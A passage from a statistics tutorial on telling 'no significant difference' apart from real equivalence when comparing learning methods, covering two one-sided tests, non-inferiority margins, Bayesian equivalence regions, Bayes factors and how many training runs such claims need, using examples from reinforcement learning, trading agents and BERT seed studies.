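The second test improves on reading every non-significant result as "no difference". It lets an author state how large an advantage the data exclude, and it rightly leaves most of the short studies unresolved. Its main weakness is that it limits only how much better the new policy could be, not how much worse. Suppose a new policy's annual Sharpe ratio is 1.85 lower than the benchmark's, with a standard error of 1.0. The difference is not significant, and the upper end of the interval is 0.11, so the test accepts the finding. But the lower end is −3.81, so the new policy may be far worse. Accepted findings can therefore support the claim that a policy offers no worthwhile improvement, but not that it performs as well as the benchmark. This may also explain why the test accepted six findings based on less than two years of data. With so short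 a history, it could exclude an advantage of 0.14 only if the modified portfolio had done clearly worse or its returns were almost perfectly correlated with the benchmark's.

### Agora against PPO

The Agora paper compares two learned traders on new data. The portfolios held Chinese stocks from the CSI 1000, an index of smaller companies, over 91 trading days from January to May 2026. Agora's annualized Sharpe ratio was 1.87, while the best competitor, a signal search trained with PPO, had 1.33.

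The main test compared average daily returns, using a standard error that allows for dependence between nearby days. Its null hypothesis was that Agora's mean return was no higher than the competitor's. Against PPO, the t statistic was 0.19 and the one-sided p-value was 0.42, so the test did not reject the null hypothesis.

The text attributes this to noise "despite a 1.5-Sharpe-unit point-estimate gap". A gap of that size appears in the results only for portfolios built from each method's top 20 signals (2.17 against 0.63). The test compared portfolios of 30 signals, for which the main table gives a difference of 0.54. A second table, with Sharpe ratios calculated from daily portfolio values, gives 1.99 for Agora and 1.20 for PPO, a difference of 0.79. The uncertainty is several times larger than either difference, with separate 95% intervals of −2.12 to 6.10 for Agora and −1.97 to 4.37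 for PPO.

Agora's portfolio ended the five-month period up 10.5% and PPO's up 6.7%, a difference of about 3.5 percentage points in logarithmic returns. If that difference is 0.19 standard errors, one standard error is about 18 points, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −33 to 40 points.

If the true gap in annual Sharpe ratio were 0.54 and the correlation were 0.5, a one-sided test on 91 days of data would detect the gap only about 9% of the time. A non-significant result would therefore raise the odds of equality over a gap of this size by a factor of only 1.05. Reaching 80% power with a two-sided test would take about 27 years of data.

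Another comparison in the same table shows why the result should not be read as a tie. The researchers attribute much of Agora's success to its ability to add to its libraries of metrics and trading tools, and they also ran a version without that ability. Its Sharpe ratio was −0.38, which is 2.25 lower than the complete system's, but the difference was still not significant (p = 0.088). If non-significance meant equality, we would have to conclude that the ability has no effect.

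The variation between seeds further weakens the comparison of methods. Across three seeds, PPO's Sharpe ratio ranged from the −3.06 mentioned earlier to the 1.33 used here, with an average of −0.76 and a standard deviation of 2.2. The researchers consider Agora's lead of 2.6 over this average the stronger evidence that Agora is better. But Agora had only one full run, which took about 60 hours and 4,500 calls to a language model, so nobody knows how much its results vary. If they varied as much as PPO's, a gap of 2.6 between one run and the average of three would have a p-value of about 0.4. All four runs also traded through the same 91 days, so even this calculation leaves out the chance that those days happened to suit one method better.

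A supplementary analysis errs in the opposite direction, overstating the evidence for a difference. It treats the 30 individual signals behind each portfolio as independent, and Agora comes out significantly better than all seven competitors, with p-values that round to zero. But the signals share the same days and stocks, so this repeats the error of counting episodes as runs. The researchers acknowledge this and treat the tests as descriptive. The supplementary table also gives the median Sharpe ratio of Agora's signals as 2.46, while the main table gives 1.06.

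The results show that Agora's portfolio earned more than this PPO portfolio in early 2026. They do not establish which portfolio has the higher expected return or which method usually produces the better portfolio, and they provide almost no evidence that the two are equally good.

### Learned portfolios against equal weighting

Aarnio (2025), in *AI-Driven Portfolio Management*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku, used a much longer test period. He trained PPO, DDPG and A2C, a third reinforcement learning algorithm, to divide money among ten large American companies. He trained them on prices from 2010 to 2019 and tested them on prices from 2020 to 2024. The benchmark kept a tenth of the money in each stock.

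| Strategy | Annual Sharpe ratio | Difference from equal weighting | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | 1.075 | – | – |
| DDPG | 0.916 | −0.159 | 0.474 |
| A2C | 0.840 | −0.235 | 0.467 |
| PPO | 0.805 | −0.270 | 0.501 |

The p-values come from Ledoit and Wolf's bootstrap with blocks of 21 trading days. The data support Aarnio's conclusion that there is no decisive evidence that the learned agents improve on equal weighting. He also writes that the strategies "performed comparably in a statistical sense", and that the test would probably have detected a true difference of moderate size. This claim about detection conflicts with his own remarks that the test period was far too short and the test's power was limited.

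O'Connor's method of recovering a standard error from a p-value gives a rough estimate of how precise each comparison was. For PPO, a difference of 0.270 with a p-value of 0.501 implies a standard error of about 0.40 and a 95% interval from −1.06 to 0.52. The test had about a 24% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.5. For DDPG, the standard error is about 0.22, and the chance of detecting the same difference is about 61%.

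However, there is some reason to distrust the p-values, which are all close to 0.5 even though the largest difference is 1.7 times the smallest. A bootstrap test has to subtract the observed difference from the resampled differences so that they center on zero. If a program omits this step, about half of the resampled differences exceed the observed one whatever the data, so the p-value is always near 0.5. Aarnio describes the correct procedure, so the p-values may all be close to 0.5 by coincidence.

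The formula for independent normal returns provides a check that does not rely on the p-values. Strategies that always hold the same ten stocks should have highly correlated returns. If the correlation was 0.9, five years of data give a 95% interval of about ±0.39, and 80% power only for a difference of at least 0.56. PPO could then have anything from a disadvantage of 0.66 to an advantage of about 0.12. On this assumption, the thesis contains evidence against a large benefit from learning, since none of the three agents is likely to be better than equal weighting by more than about 0.25. The evidence against their being considerably worse is much weaker.

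These intervals are for the long-run Sharpe ratio. The Sharpe ratio over a limited future period is more uncertain, because chance will also affect returns in that period. O'Connor's adjustment multiplies the standard error by √(1 + *T*/*H*), where *T* is the length of the history and *H* the length of the future period. For the year after a five-year test, the factor is about 2.45, which widens ±0.39 to about ±0.96.

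The tests also cover only three trained agents. Aarnio repeated the training with other seeds, though for fewer steps, and found that the median Sharpe ratios again clustered around the benchmark's. This makes it less likely that unlucky seeds explain the result, but all of those agents traded over the same five years.

### A small improvement without a test

Short histories are just as much of a problem for claims that one trading policy is better than another. Ouyang and Lee (2026), in *FinATOM*, trained a language model to divide money among five exchange-traded funds, first by imitating a conventional portfolio rule and then by reinforcement learning. Over 709 trading days, the second stage raised the Sharpe ratio from 1.428 to 1.529. They trained each version with one seed and make no claim of statistical significance, but they point out that the difference could be tested with either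 the Jobson–Korkie–Memmel test or Ledoit and Wolf's bootstrap, since both versions have returns for the same days.

By the formula, a difference of 0.10 over 709 days is significant only if the returns have a correlation above about 0.996. Two versions of one model could be that correlated, since the second started from the first and a penalty kept it close to the original portfolio rule. At a correlation of 0.99, the 95% interval would run from about −0.06 to 0.27. The test would not reject equality, but the interval would exclude any large loss from the second stage. With a correlation of 0.5, two policies would need about 140 years of data to reach the same precision.

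## What kind of test can support a claim of equivalence?

If the two versions of FinATOM had highly correlated returns, the evidence that they perform similarly would be the narrow confidence interval, which would exclude a large loss. An equivalence test formalizes this reasoning. It requires the researcher to choose an equivalence margin, the smallest difference in performance that would matter in practice.

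### Reversing the hypotheses

An equivalence test replaces the usual null hypothesis of equal means with the hypothesis that the means differ by at least the margin. If Δ is the true difference and δ the margin, the hypotheses are

$$H_0: |\Delta| \ge \delta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: |\Delta| < \delta$$

In an equivalence test, the researcher who claims equivalence has to produce evidence against a relevant difference, and noisy data make that harder. Training each method only twice almost guarantees a non-significant difference, but it makes an equivalence test very unlikely to establish equivalence. With two seeds per DDPG variant and the original standard deviations, the 90% interval would extend more than 3,400 points to either side of the observed difference.

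This approach comes from drug testing, where the maker of a generic drug must show that its product delivers about as much of the drug to the bloodstream as the original. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, criticized the usual method of the time. Analysts tested for a difference at the 0.05 level and accepted a non-significant result as evidence of equivalence if the test had an estimated power of at least 80% against the margin. This method avoids the circularity of observed power because it calculates power from the margin instead of the observed difference, but it can make equivalence easier to conclude when the data are less precise.

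In Schuirmann's example, the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. A researcher using the power approach would conclude that the drugs are equivalent if the standard error were 6, but not if it were 2, because the greater precision makes the difference significant. The approach also has no fixed error rate. If the true difference equals the margin, the probability of wrongly concluding equivalence can reach 6% in a study with 10 degrees of freedom and almost 10% with 40, and it approaches 20% in very large studies.

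### Two one-sided tests

Schuirmann recommended two one-sided tests, now known as TOST, which split the null hypothesis into two parts. The lower test asks whether the data rule out a difference of −δ or less, and the upper test asks whether they rule out a difference of δ or more. A researcher may conclude equivalence only if both tests reject. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives a version based on Welch's t-test, which uses the familiar standard error and degrees of freedom but shifts the observed difference *d* by the margin:

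$$t_L = \frac{d + \delta}{SE}, \qquad t_U = \frac{d - \delta}{SE}$$

At the 0.05 level, the lower test rejects if *t*_L is at least the 95th percentile of the t-distribution, and the upper test rejects if *t*_U is at most the negative of that value. The p-value of the whole procedure is the larger of the two tests' p-values.

Colas and colleagues did not set a margin for the DDPG comparison, so take 350 points as an illustration, about a tenth of action noise's mean return. With five seeds per variant, the difference was 1,382 points, the standard error was 745 and the threshold is 1.88. The two statistics are

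$$t_L = \frac{1382 + 350}{745} \approx 2.32, \qquad t_U = \frac{1382 - 350}{745} \approx 1.38$$

The lower test rejects (p = 0.026), which is evidence against parameter noise being worse by 350 points or more. The upper test would need a statistic of −1.88 or lower to reject, but its p-value is about 0.90. Parameter noise could easily be better by more than 350 points, so the researcher cannot conclude equivalence.

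A confidence interval leads to the same decision. Rearranging the two conditions, with *t** for the threshold, gives

$$d - t^{*} \cdot SE \ge -\delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad d + t^{*} \cdot SE \le \delta$$

The left-hand sides are the ends of a 90% confidence interval, which leaves 5% in each tail. TOST at the 0.05 level therefore supports a claim of equivalence when the 90% interval lies inside the margin. For the five-seed DDPG comparison, the interval runs from about −20 to 2,780 points, far beyond the margin of 350.

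Using a 90% interval to test for equivalence gives an error rate of at most 5%, not 10%, if the assumptions of the t-test hold. The true difference cannot be both below −δ and above δ, so at most one of the two one-sided null hypotheses is true. To conclude equivalence wrongly, a researcher must reject that true hypothesis, which happens at most 5% of the time. In simulations by Knopov and Shvai with 2 to 20 runs per method and a true difference equal to the margin, the highest error rate in 108 settings was 6.3%, about what chance would produce among so many settings. The rare failed runs discussed earlier can still raise the rate well above 5%.

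In Schuirmann's example, with an observed difference of 10 units, TOST concludes equivalence when the standard error is 2 but not when it is 6. If the standard error is above about 11, it cannot conclude equivalence even when the observed difference is zero. TOST also could not have concluded equivalence in the five-seed DDPG experiment, because the 90% interval for the difference would have been about ±1,400 points even if the two observed means had been identical. More powerful equivalence tests exist, but Lakens considers the gain too small to justify the added complexity.

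### Four possible results

A researcher can run the ordinary test and the equivalence test on the same data. The table shows the four combinations of results for a margin of 350 points. The first three intervals are invented, and the last is from the five-seed DDPG comparison.

| Test for a difference | Test for equivalence | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not significant | Significant | −115 to 215 | Equivalent |
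| Significant | Significant | 101 to 299 | Different, but within the margin |
| Significant | Not significant | 271 to 929 | Different, equivalence not shown |
| Not significant | Not significant | −20 to 2,780 | Undecided |

A non-significant difference alone does not show whether two conditions are equivalent or the data are inconclusive. Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, simulated a trial of meditation for back pain with 664 patients. On a 100 mm scale, pain fell by 1.9 mm more with meditation than without it (p = 0.10). The DDPG comparison has the same p-value, but the trial supports equivalence. Harms and Lakens set the margin at 9 mm, the point at which patients begin to describe themselves as slightly better. At their strict significance level of 0.01, the matching 98% confidence interval runs from about −4.6 to 0.8 mm, well inside the margin.

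Small differences become statistically significant when a study has enough data, so two results can be both significantly different and equivalent. Knopov and Shvai found a difference of 0.40 percentage points between two learning rates on a language task, with a 90% interval of 0.28 to 0.52 points and an equivalence margin of 1 point. The interval excludes zero but lies within the margin, so the learning rates perform differently, but the difference is too small to matter by that standard.

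Ten seeds are enough to decide the DDPG comparison. The 90% interval for parameter noise's advantage runs from about 630 to 2,630 points, so the variants differ by more than the margin. A one-sided test of the null hypothesis that the advantage is 350 points or less gives a p-value of about 0.02.

### When a policy only has to be no worse

Someone who wants to replace a policy often doesn't mind if the new one is better. A non-inferiority test therefore uses only the one-sided test whose null hypothesis is that the new policy is worse by the margin or more.

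Suppose a laboratory uses action noise and is considering switching to parameter noise. A non-inferiority test on the five-seed data rejects a loss of 350 points or more (p = 0.026), so parameter noise is non-inferior at the 0.05 level even though equivalence is undecided. The result is fragile, because the test narrowly fails at the stricter 0.025 level, where the lower end of the 95% interval is about −360, slightly beyond the margin.

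A laboratory that uses parameter noise and wants to switch to action noise would get the opposite answer from the same scores. It would have to rule out that action noise is worse by 350 points or more, and the p-value for that test is 0.90. Researchers should decide before the experiment which method is the candidate replacement, because choosing afterwards would give them two chances to find non-inferiority.

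O'Connor's follow-up test for Sharpe ratios is one of the two one-sided tests that make up TOST, and it can rule out only a worthwhile improvement. An investor who wants to replace an expensive policy with a cheap one needs the other, the non-inferiority test, which can rule out a meaningful loss in performance.

### Choosing the margin

The choice of margin should depend on the decision that the comparison will inform. Schuirmann left that choice to experts in medicine and drug formulation, and explicitly not to the statistician. Knopov and Shvai compared two ways of training an image model, using a margin of 0.01 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of familiar from unfamiliar images. One method was more complicated to implement and tune, and they judged that a gain of less than 0.01 would not justify the extra work.

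The margin can also come from a theory. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, imagine a drug that halves the force of a muscle. Earlier work suggests that the muscle's pH would have to fall by about 0.3 for acidification to be the cause. They set a margin of 0.1, so a finding of equivalence in pH would count against acidification as a sufficient explanation. Some fields have a standard margin. For two drugs to count as equivalent, the 90% interval for the ratio of their average effects on measures such as blood concentration must lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

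When neither practice nor theory suggests a margin, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the researcher has the resources to detect reliably. Knopov and Shvai do not use this fallback. It works badly for small experiments. In the five-seed DDPG comparison, the margin would be about 2,400 points, so researchers would have to treat a loss of two-thirds of the mean return as negligible. The test would be inconclusive even with that margin. Lakens argues that such a margin at least makes the weakness of the data obvious if researchers report it next to the claim.

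For replications, Lakens describes a margin based on the original study. One experiment had found that exposure to organic food made people judge others more harshly, but a replication with 184 participants found a difference of 0.03 points on a seven-point scale. The replication team set the margin at the effect the original study had a 33% chance of detecting, which Lakens gives as 0.384 points. The two one-sided tests rejected effects at least that large in either direction (p = 0.001 and 0.004), so the effect is probably too small for the original study to have detected reliably. An effect smaller than the margin might still matter.

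A margin in standard deviations also has the disadvantage of growing with the noise. Half a standard deviation is about 590 points in the five-seed DDPG comparison, and it would be about 1,180 if the seeds varied twice as much. Less reliable methods would get a wider margin for equivalence. A fixed number of points avoids this. A percentage of the baseline's mean is easy to interpret, but the mean is an estimate, so the margin depends on the sample. A tenth of action noise's mean was 352 points with five seeds and 369 with ten.

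Any margin can be criticized as arbitrary. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) acknowledges that no limits are uniquely correct, and Tomek and colleagues accept that researchers will disagree but write that "this subjectivity is not a flaw". Readers can dispute a stated margin, but if a researcher claims "no difference" without one, readers cannot tell how large a difference that researcher would ignore.

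*Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) argues that two classifiers never have exactly the same accuracy, so a test for exact equality will always find a difference given enough data. In one of its comparisons, the p-value was 0.077 with 15 measurements and 0.048 with 100, although the two classifiers' mean accuracies almost certainly differed by less than 1 percentage point. An engineer choosing between them would learn little from the change in significance.

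Choosing the margin after seeing the data is a more serious problem. Every interval fits inside some margin, so a researcher who waited for the DDPG results could set a margin of 2,800 points and declare equivalence. The 5% error rate applies only if the researcher fixes the margin beforehand. Knopov and Shvai acknowledge that they chose the 0.01 margin for their image model retrospectively, and they present that analysis as an illustration.

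Reporting the interval as well as the verdict helps, because readers can see how close the result was and apply their own margin. On another language task, Knopov and Shvai's 90% interval for the difference between two learning rates ran from 0.67 to 1.01 percentage points, which narrowly fails to show equivalence within 1 point but easily shows it within 2.

### The probability of practical equivalence

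TOST limits how often researchers wrongly claim equivalence, but it does not give the probability that two particular methods are equivalent. A Bayesian analysis can give that probability if the researcher supplies a prior, a probability distribution for the true difference before seeing the data. Updating the prior with the data gives the posterior distribution. The probability of equivalence is the posterior probability that the true difference lies inside the margin, a range Bayesian statisticians call the region of practical equivalence, or ROPE.

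Benavoli and colleagues applied this method to five types of classifier on 54 data sets, with a region of ±1 percentage point of accuracy. They declared two classifiers equivalent if the region contained more than 95% of the posterior probability, and different if more than 95% lay on one side of it. Otherwise they made no decision. The 95% threshold corresponds to judging a wrong decision 20 times as bad as no decision, since deciding is then worthwhile only when the probability of being wrong is below 5%.

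The ordinary test found no significant difference in 341 of the 540 comparisons. Only 74 of these (22%) met the standard for equivalence, and the other 267 remained undecided. Of the 74, 40 came from a single pair, a decision tree and a slightly modified version of it. Among the other nine pairs, only 34 of 291 non-significant results (12%) met the standard.

Benavoli and colleagues used a prior that gives the posterior the same t-distribution as the ordinary test. With a flat prior, which is approximately equivalent, the five-seed DDPG data give parameter noise a 90% probability of being better by more than 350 points and a 3% probability of being worse by more than 350. The probability of practical equivalence, meaning a difference of at most 350 points either way, is about 8% (the percentages are rounded). None of these probabilities reaches 95%, so the result is again undecided.

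With such a prior, the probabilities below and above the region equal the p-values of the two one-sided tests. TOST requires each to be below 5%, while Benavoli and colleagues require their sum to be below 5%. Their rule is therefore slightly stricter than TOST, although its interpretation differs.

Other priors can change the answer. The table uses normal priors centered on zero, under which large differences are less likely than small ones.

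| Prior for the difference | Probability of equivalence before the data | After five seeds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Not defined | 8% | Undecided |
| Normal, standard deviation 500 points | 52% | 41% | Undecided |
| Normal, standard deviation 150 points | 98.0% | 97.6% | Equivalent |

The last prior leads to a verdict of equivalence even though the data slightly lowered the probability of equivalence. Someone who holds this prior is almost certain of equivalence before seeing the data, and five noisy runs cannot change that. Even the ten-seed data, with an observed difference of 1,633 points, would lower the probability only to about 96%. A claim based on posterior probability should therefore include the prior probability of equivalence and the results with other reasonable priors.

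*Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values in Bayesian Estimation* (Kruschke, 2018) bases the decision on an interval instead of the region's total probability. This highest-density interval contains the most plausible values, which together usually hold 95% of the posterior probability. The researcher accepts practical equivalence if the interval lies entirely inside the region, rejects it if the interval lies entirely outside, and makes no decision if the interval crosses an edge. With a flat prior, accepting equivalence amounts to requiring that the 95% confidence interval lie inside the margin, which is stricter than TOST's requirement that the 90% interval do so.

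*The HDI + ROPE Decision Rule Is Logically Incoherent* objects that this rule can give different answers for the same data and beliefs. Which values have the highest density depends on the scale, so converting returns to logarithms, for example, can move one end of the interval across the edge of the region, even if the researcher converts the region too. Changing the scale does not affect the total probability inside the region or a decision based on an interval that leaves equal probability in each tail.

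### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. One hypothesis is usually exact equality. The other is that a difference exists, with a prior π(Δ) that describes how large it might be. The Bayes factor in favor of equality is

$$BF_{01} = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid \Delta = 0)}{\int p(\text{data} \mid \Delta)\,\pi(\Delta)\,d\Delta}$$

A Bayes factor of 5 for equality multiplies the odds of equality by 5, whatever they were before. Unlike the earlier odds calculation, it uses the actual scores and averages over a range of possible differences.

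Researchers often require a Bayes factor of about 3 before accepting either hypothesis. *Is there a bilingual advantage in the ANT task?*, a study of attention in children, calculated the factor in favor of a difference rather than equality. It therefore accepted equality if the factor was below 0.3, as it was in all four comparisons. It also plotted the posterior probability inside the region of practical equivalence against the region's width, so readers can choose their own margin.

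For the five-seed DDPG scores, the Bayes factor depends heavily on the size of the difference expected under the alternative hypothesis. The priors below are again normal distributions centered on zero.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Bayes factor in favor of equality |
|---|---|
| 500 points | 0.75 |
| 1,500 points | 0.62 |
| 5,000 points | 1.4 |
| 20,000 points | 5.2 |

With the narrower priors, the scores slightly favor a difference, but none of the first three Bayes factors is large enough to decide. With the widest prior, the Bayes factor crosses the threshold in favor of equality, even though parameter noise did 39% better in the experiment. This prior assigns most of its probability to differences of many thousands of points, which fit the scores very badly. They lower the alternative's average fit, so equality looks good by comparison. A prior that seems cautious because it allows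 for almost any difference can therefore produce false support for equality.

More data help when the prior is reasonable. With ten seeds and a prior standard deviation of 1,500 points, the Bayes factor is about 7 in favor of a difference. But even a large factor in favor of equality would only show that exact equality predicts the data better than one particular alternative. In machine learning, Benavoli and colleagues usually prefer to estimate the difference, since the posterior also shows its likely size.

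A Bayes factor can also test the region of practical equivalence instead of exact equality. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)* (Liao, Midya and Berg, 2019) formally connects the two approaches. This factor is the odds of practical equivalence after seeing the data divided by the odds before. In the DDPG example, it is about 0.7 for the prior with a standard deviation of 500 points and 0.8 for the prior with 150. The five-seed data therefore count slightly against practical equivalence under both priors, even though one of them gives a posterior probability of 97.6%, which would lead to a claim of equivalence.

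## How many runs does a claim of equivalence need?

The five-seed DDPG comparison was too small for TOST to show equivalence within 350 points, regardless of the observed means. A researcher can calculate the required number of runs in advance.

### The run-count formula

Suppose two methods have equal true means, *n* runs each and a standard deviation *s* between runs. The observed difference then varies around zero with a standard error of *s*√(2/*n*). TOST shows equivalence when the 90% interval for the difference lies between −δ and δ, where δ is the margin. With enough runs for a normal approximation, this interval extends 1.645 standard errors to either side of the observed difference, whose absolute value must therefore be less than δ minus 1.645 standard errors.

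For a power of 80%, this has to happen in 80% of experiments. The failures split evenly between differences that are too high and too low, 10% each, so the permitted range must extend 1.28 standard errors in each direction. The margin therefore has to be at least 1.645 + 1.28 ≈ 2.93 standard errors. In general,

$$n = \frac{2s^2\,(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{(1+\text{power})/2})^2}{\delta^2}$$

At a significance level of 0.05, showing equivalence takes about 17.1 × (*s*/δ)² runs for 80% power and 21.6 × (*s*/δ)² for 90%. Detecting a difference as large as the margin takes 15.7 × (*s*/δ)² runs at 80% power, so showing equivalence takes only about 9% more. Claims of equivalence need many runs mainly because useful margins are often small compared with the variation between seeds.

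In the DDPG comparison, the pooled standard deviation (the square root of the average of the two variances) is about 1,179 points. With a margin of 350, the formula gives about 195 runs per variant. With fewer than about 60, the interval would usually be too wide to fit within the margin, whatever the observed means. Few researchers train nearly that many. In *AdaStop*, Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) counted the runs in reinforcement learning papers from a major 2022 conference. Of the 18 papers that used the same family of simulated robots as Half-Cheetah, 11 had three to five runs and only three had more than ten.

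### When the true difference is not zero

The formula assumes exactly equal means, which is the most favorable case. A true difference uses up part of the margin and leaves less room for chance. Once it is a sizable share of the margin, nearly all failures occur on one side, and the required number of runs is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{2s^2\,(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{\text{power}})^2}{(\delta - |\Delta|)^2}$$

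For methods as variable as the DDPG variants and a margin of 350 points, 80% power requires:

| True difference | Runs per method |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 195 |
| 100 points | 277 |
| 175 points | 561 |
| 300 points | about 6,900 |
| 350 points or more | no number is enough |

If the true difference equals the margin, the null hypothesis of TOST is true, and the test is designed to reject it at most 5% of the time. More runs only bring the estimate closer to 350. The two DDPG variants probably belong in the last row, since the ten-seed interval for parameter noise's advantage began at about 630 points. The figure of 195 is what a laboratory would have planned after the first five seeds if it expected equality.

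A non-inferiority test needs fewer runs than an equivalence test because it only has to rule out that the new method is worse by more than the margin. If the two methods have equal means, it takes about 141 runs per method instead of 195. If the new method's true mean is 350 points higher, 36 runs per method are enough.

### An experiment that could hardly succeed

Knopov and Shvai applied the formula to the image-model comparison with the 0.01 margin. Each method had two runs, scored on a scale where 1 is perfect. The standard method scored 0.6998 and 0.7047, and the newer one 0.7003 and 0.7155. The means differed by 0.0056, which is within the margin, but TOST did not show equivalence. Its p-value was 0.33, and the 90% interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043, almost four times as wide as the allowed range of −0.01 to 0.01.

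With two runs per method, Welch's test has at most two degrees of freedom, so the interval extends at least 2.92 estimated standard errors on each side of the estimated difference. To show equivalence within 0.01, the estimated standard error had to be below 0.0034, but it was 0.0080. The test could have shown equivalence only if each method's two runs had happened to agree unusually closely. This happened in about 3% of simulated experiments with two equal methods and the observed variance.

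The simulation assumes a true difference of zero and takes only the variance from the data, so it avoids the circularity of the "observed power" discussed earlier. Four runs give a poor estimate of that variance, but even if the variance were at the low end of its plausible range, the experiment would have had only about a one-in-five chance of success.

Again assuming that the methods are equal, the formula gives 11 runs per method for 80% power, or 12 after allowing for the t-distribution. If the true difference were the observed 0.0056, an experiment with 12 runs per method would show equivalence only 36% of the time, and 80% power would require about 42. Halving the margin to 0.005 would raise the number of runs needed for equal methods from 12 to 45. These figures are rough, since uncertainty in the variance alone means that the 12 could plausibly be anything from 4 to about 430.

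### The formula on real training runs

For a second case, Knopov and Shvai used public collections with many more runs, including the 1,000 small image classifiers and the 25 pretrained copies of BERT described earlier. The number of runs required for a margin of 1 percentage point of accuracy varied enormously:

| Models and task | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Runs per method for 80% power |
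|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 1.36 | 33 |
| BERT, sentiment | 0.49 | 5 |
| BERT, large test of textual entailment | 0.21 | 5 |
| BERT, small test of textual entailment | 6.09 | 636 |

The formula gives only 3 runs for the large test of textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Knopov and Shvai raise every result below 5 to 5, because the formula was unreliable for smaller experiments in their simulations. On the small test, even a margin of 5 points would take 27 runs per method. A customary number of seeds therefore makes little sense, since five can be enough for one task and far too few for another with the same model and training recipe.

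Knopov and Shvai also used the 1,000 classifiers to check the formula. They repeatedly drew two separate groups from the collection, so the true difference was zero, and applied TOST. With 12 runs per group and a margin of 1.73 points, the formula predicted that 83% of the tests would succeed, and 79% did. With five runs per group, it predicted 12%, but 38% succeeded. Small groups seldom include one of the rare bad seeds, so their scores usually vary less than the whole collection's.

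To measure false claims of equivalence, they added exactly the margin to every score in one group. TOST then wrongly found equivalence at most 5.5% of the time. This suggests that skewed scores do not greatly increase the rate of false claims. However, because the check shifts every score in a group equally, it does not cover a method whose mean is lower because it occasionally fails completely.

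Both earlier comparisons of small image classifiers on ten matched seeds showed equivalence within 1 point. The two optimizers, Adam and stochastic gradient descent, differed in accuracy by 0.02 points, with a 90% interval from −0.80 to 0.77. For the two activation functions, GELU and tanh, the interval ran from −0.56 to 0.81. Even with ten pairs, the chance of showing equivalence was only roughly 40% for the optimizers and 60% for the activation functions, assuming the methods were equal and the observed variation was typical.

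Knopov and Shvai then reanalyzed every possible subset of the ten pairs. With two pairs, TOST found equivalence in 4% of subsets for the optimizers and 2% for the activation functions. With five pairs, it did so in only 7% and 9%. A researcher who stopped at five pairs would almost always have had an inconclusive result for methods that ten pairs showed to be equivalent.

A few runs can be enough when the scores vary little. On the large entailment test, where the BERT learning rates differed by 0.40 points in score, TOST showed equivalence within 1 point in 28% of the two-pair subsets and 99% of the five-pair subsets. On the sentiment test, the difference was 0.84 points, close to the 1-point margin. A new experiment on the sentiment test would need 6 runs per method if the learning rates were equally good, but 116 if the true difference were 0.84 points.

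### Planning from a pilot

The formula requires a standard deviation, which researchers often estimate from a small pilot. Knopov and Shvai tested this procedure on the 1,000 classifiers. They drew five runs per method as a pilot, put the pilot's standard deviation into the formula, and drew the number of new runs it gave for the final test. The target was 80% power, but TOST found equivalence in only 66% of trials with a margin of 1.73 points and 60% with a margin of 1 point.

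About two-thirds of the pilots led to an experiment that was too small. For the 1-point margin, the median plan had 24 runs per method instead of 33. Small pilots usually underestimate the variance, partly because they tend to miss rare bad seeds. But even with simulated, normally distributed scores, the success rate was only about 70%.

Most of the shortfall disappeared when they replaced the estimated variance with an upper confidence bound. Two groups of five have 8 degrees of freedom for the pooled variance, and the 80% upper bound is

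$$s^2_{\text{upper}} = \frac{8\,s^2}{\chi^2_{0.20,\,8}} = \frac{8\,s^2}{4.59} \approx 1.74\,s^2$$

where the denominator is the 20th percentile of the chi-squared distribution. With this bound, success rates rose to 80% for the wider margin and 78% for the narrower one. The average total for both methods, including the pilot, rose from 34 to 50 runs and from 77 to 121.

If the first five DDPG seeds served as a pilot, the same rule would raise the planned number of runs per variant from 195 to about 340. A larger pilot allows a smaller correction. With 20 runs per method, as Colas and colleagues recommend, the upper bound is about 24% above the estimated variance.

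It is safest to use the pilot runs only for planning, not in the final test. Otherwise the number of additional runs depends on scores that are also used in the test, and the test's usual error rate may no longer hold.

### What a team can do with fewer runs

Widening the margin does the most to reduce the number of runs needed. For the DDPG variants, doubling it to 700 points cuts that number from 195 to 49, and widening it to 1,000 points cuts it to 24. A wider margin is legitimate if the team sets it before the experiment and can explain why a loss of that size would not change its decision.

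Researchers can also report how large a difference the data can exclude, without declaring equivalence. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (Koobs and Koning, 2026) proposes reporting the smallest margin within which the data would show equivalence. With TOST, this margin is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval, which is about 2,780 points for the five-seed DDPG comparison and 0.043 for the image model. A bound calculated this way exceeds the size of the true difference in at least 95% of experiments.

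Koobs and Koning cite critics who object that such a margin always passes its own test, and that an identical repeat of the experiment would support the same margin only half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that the bound is still useful for decisions, because someone who knows how much harm a loss of each size would do can turn it into a limit on the harm, with the same 95% confidence. The reply is convincing as long as nobody presents the bound as proof of equivalence.

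Pairing runs by seed can also reduce the number of runs needed. With a correlation of 0.9 between matched scores, about 20 pairs could replace the 195 independent runs per variant. With a correlation of 0.5, it would take about 98 pairs. Negative correlations, like those between the matched image classifiers, increase the number of runs needed.

Reusing published runs requires no new training. Knopov and Shvai based their second case entirely on public collections, and Mathieu and colleagues reused scores released by Colas and colleagues. Pooling works only if the runs come from the same method under the same conditions. Colas and colleagues point out that Henderson and colleagues got drastically different results from different implementations of one algorithm with identical settings. Comparing the methods within each laboratory before combining the differences removes any advantage that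 a laboratory's setup gives both methods equally.

Koobs and Koning describe how to combine such studies using e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, and a value of 20 or more is enough to reject the null at the 0.05 level. E-values from independent studies can be multiplied. If two laboratories each obtain an e-value of 5 against a difference as large as the margin, neither can reject that difference alone, but together they can because the product is 25.

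### Adding runs until the answer is clear

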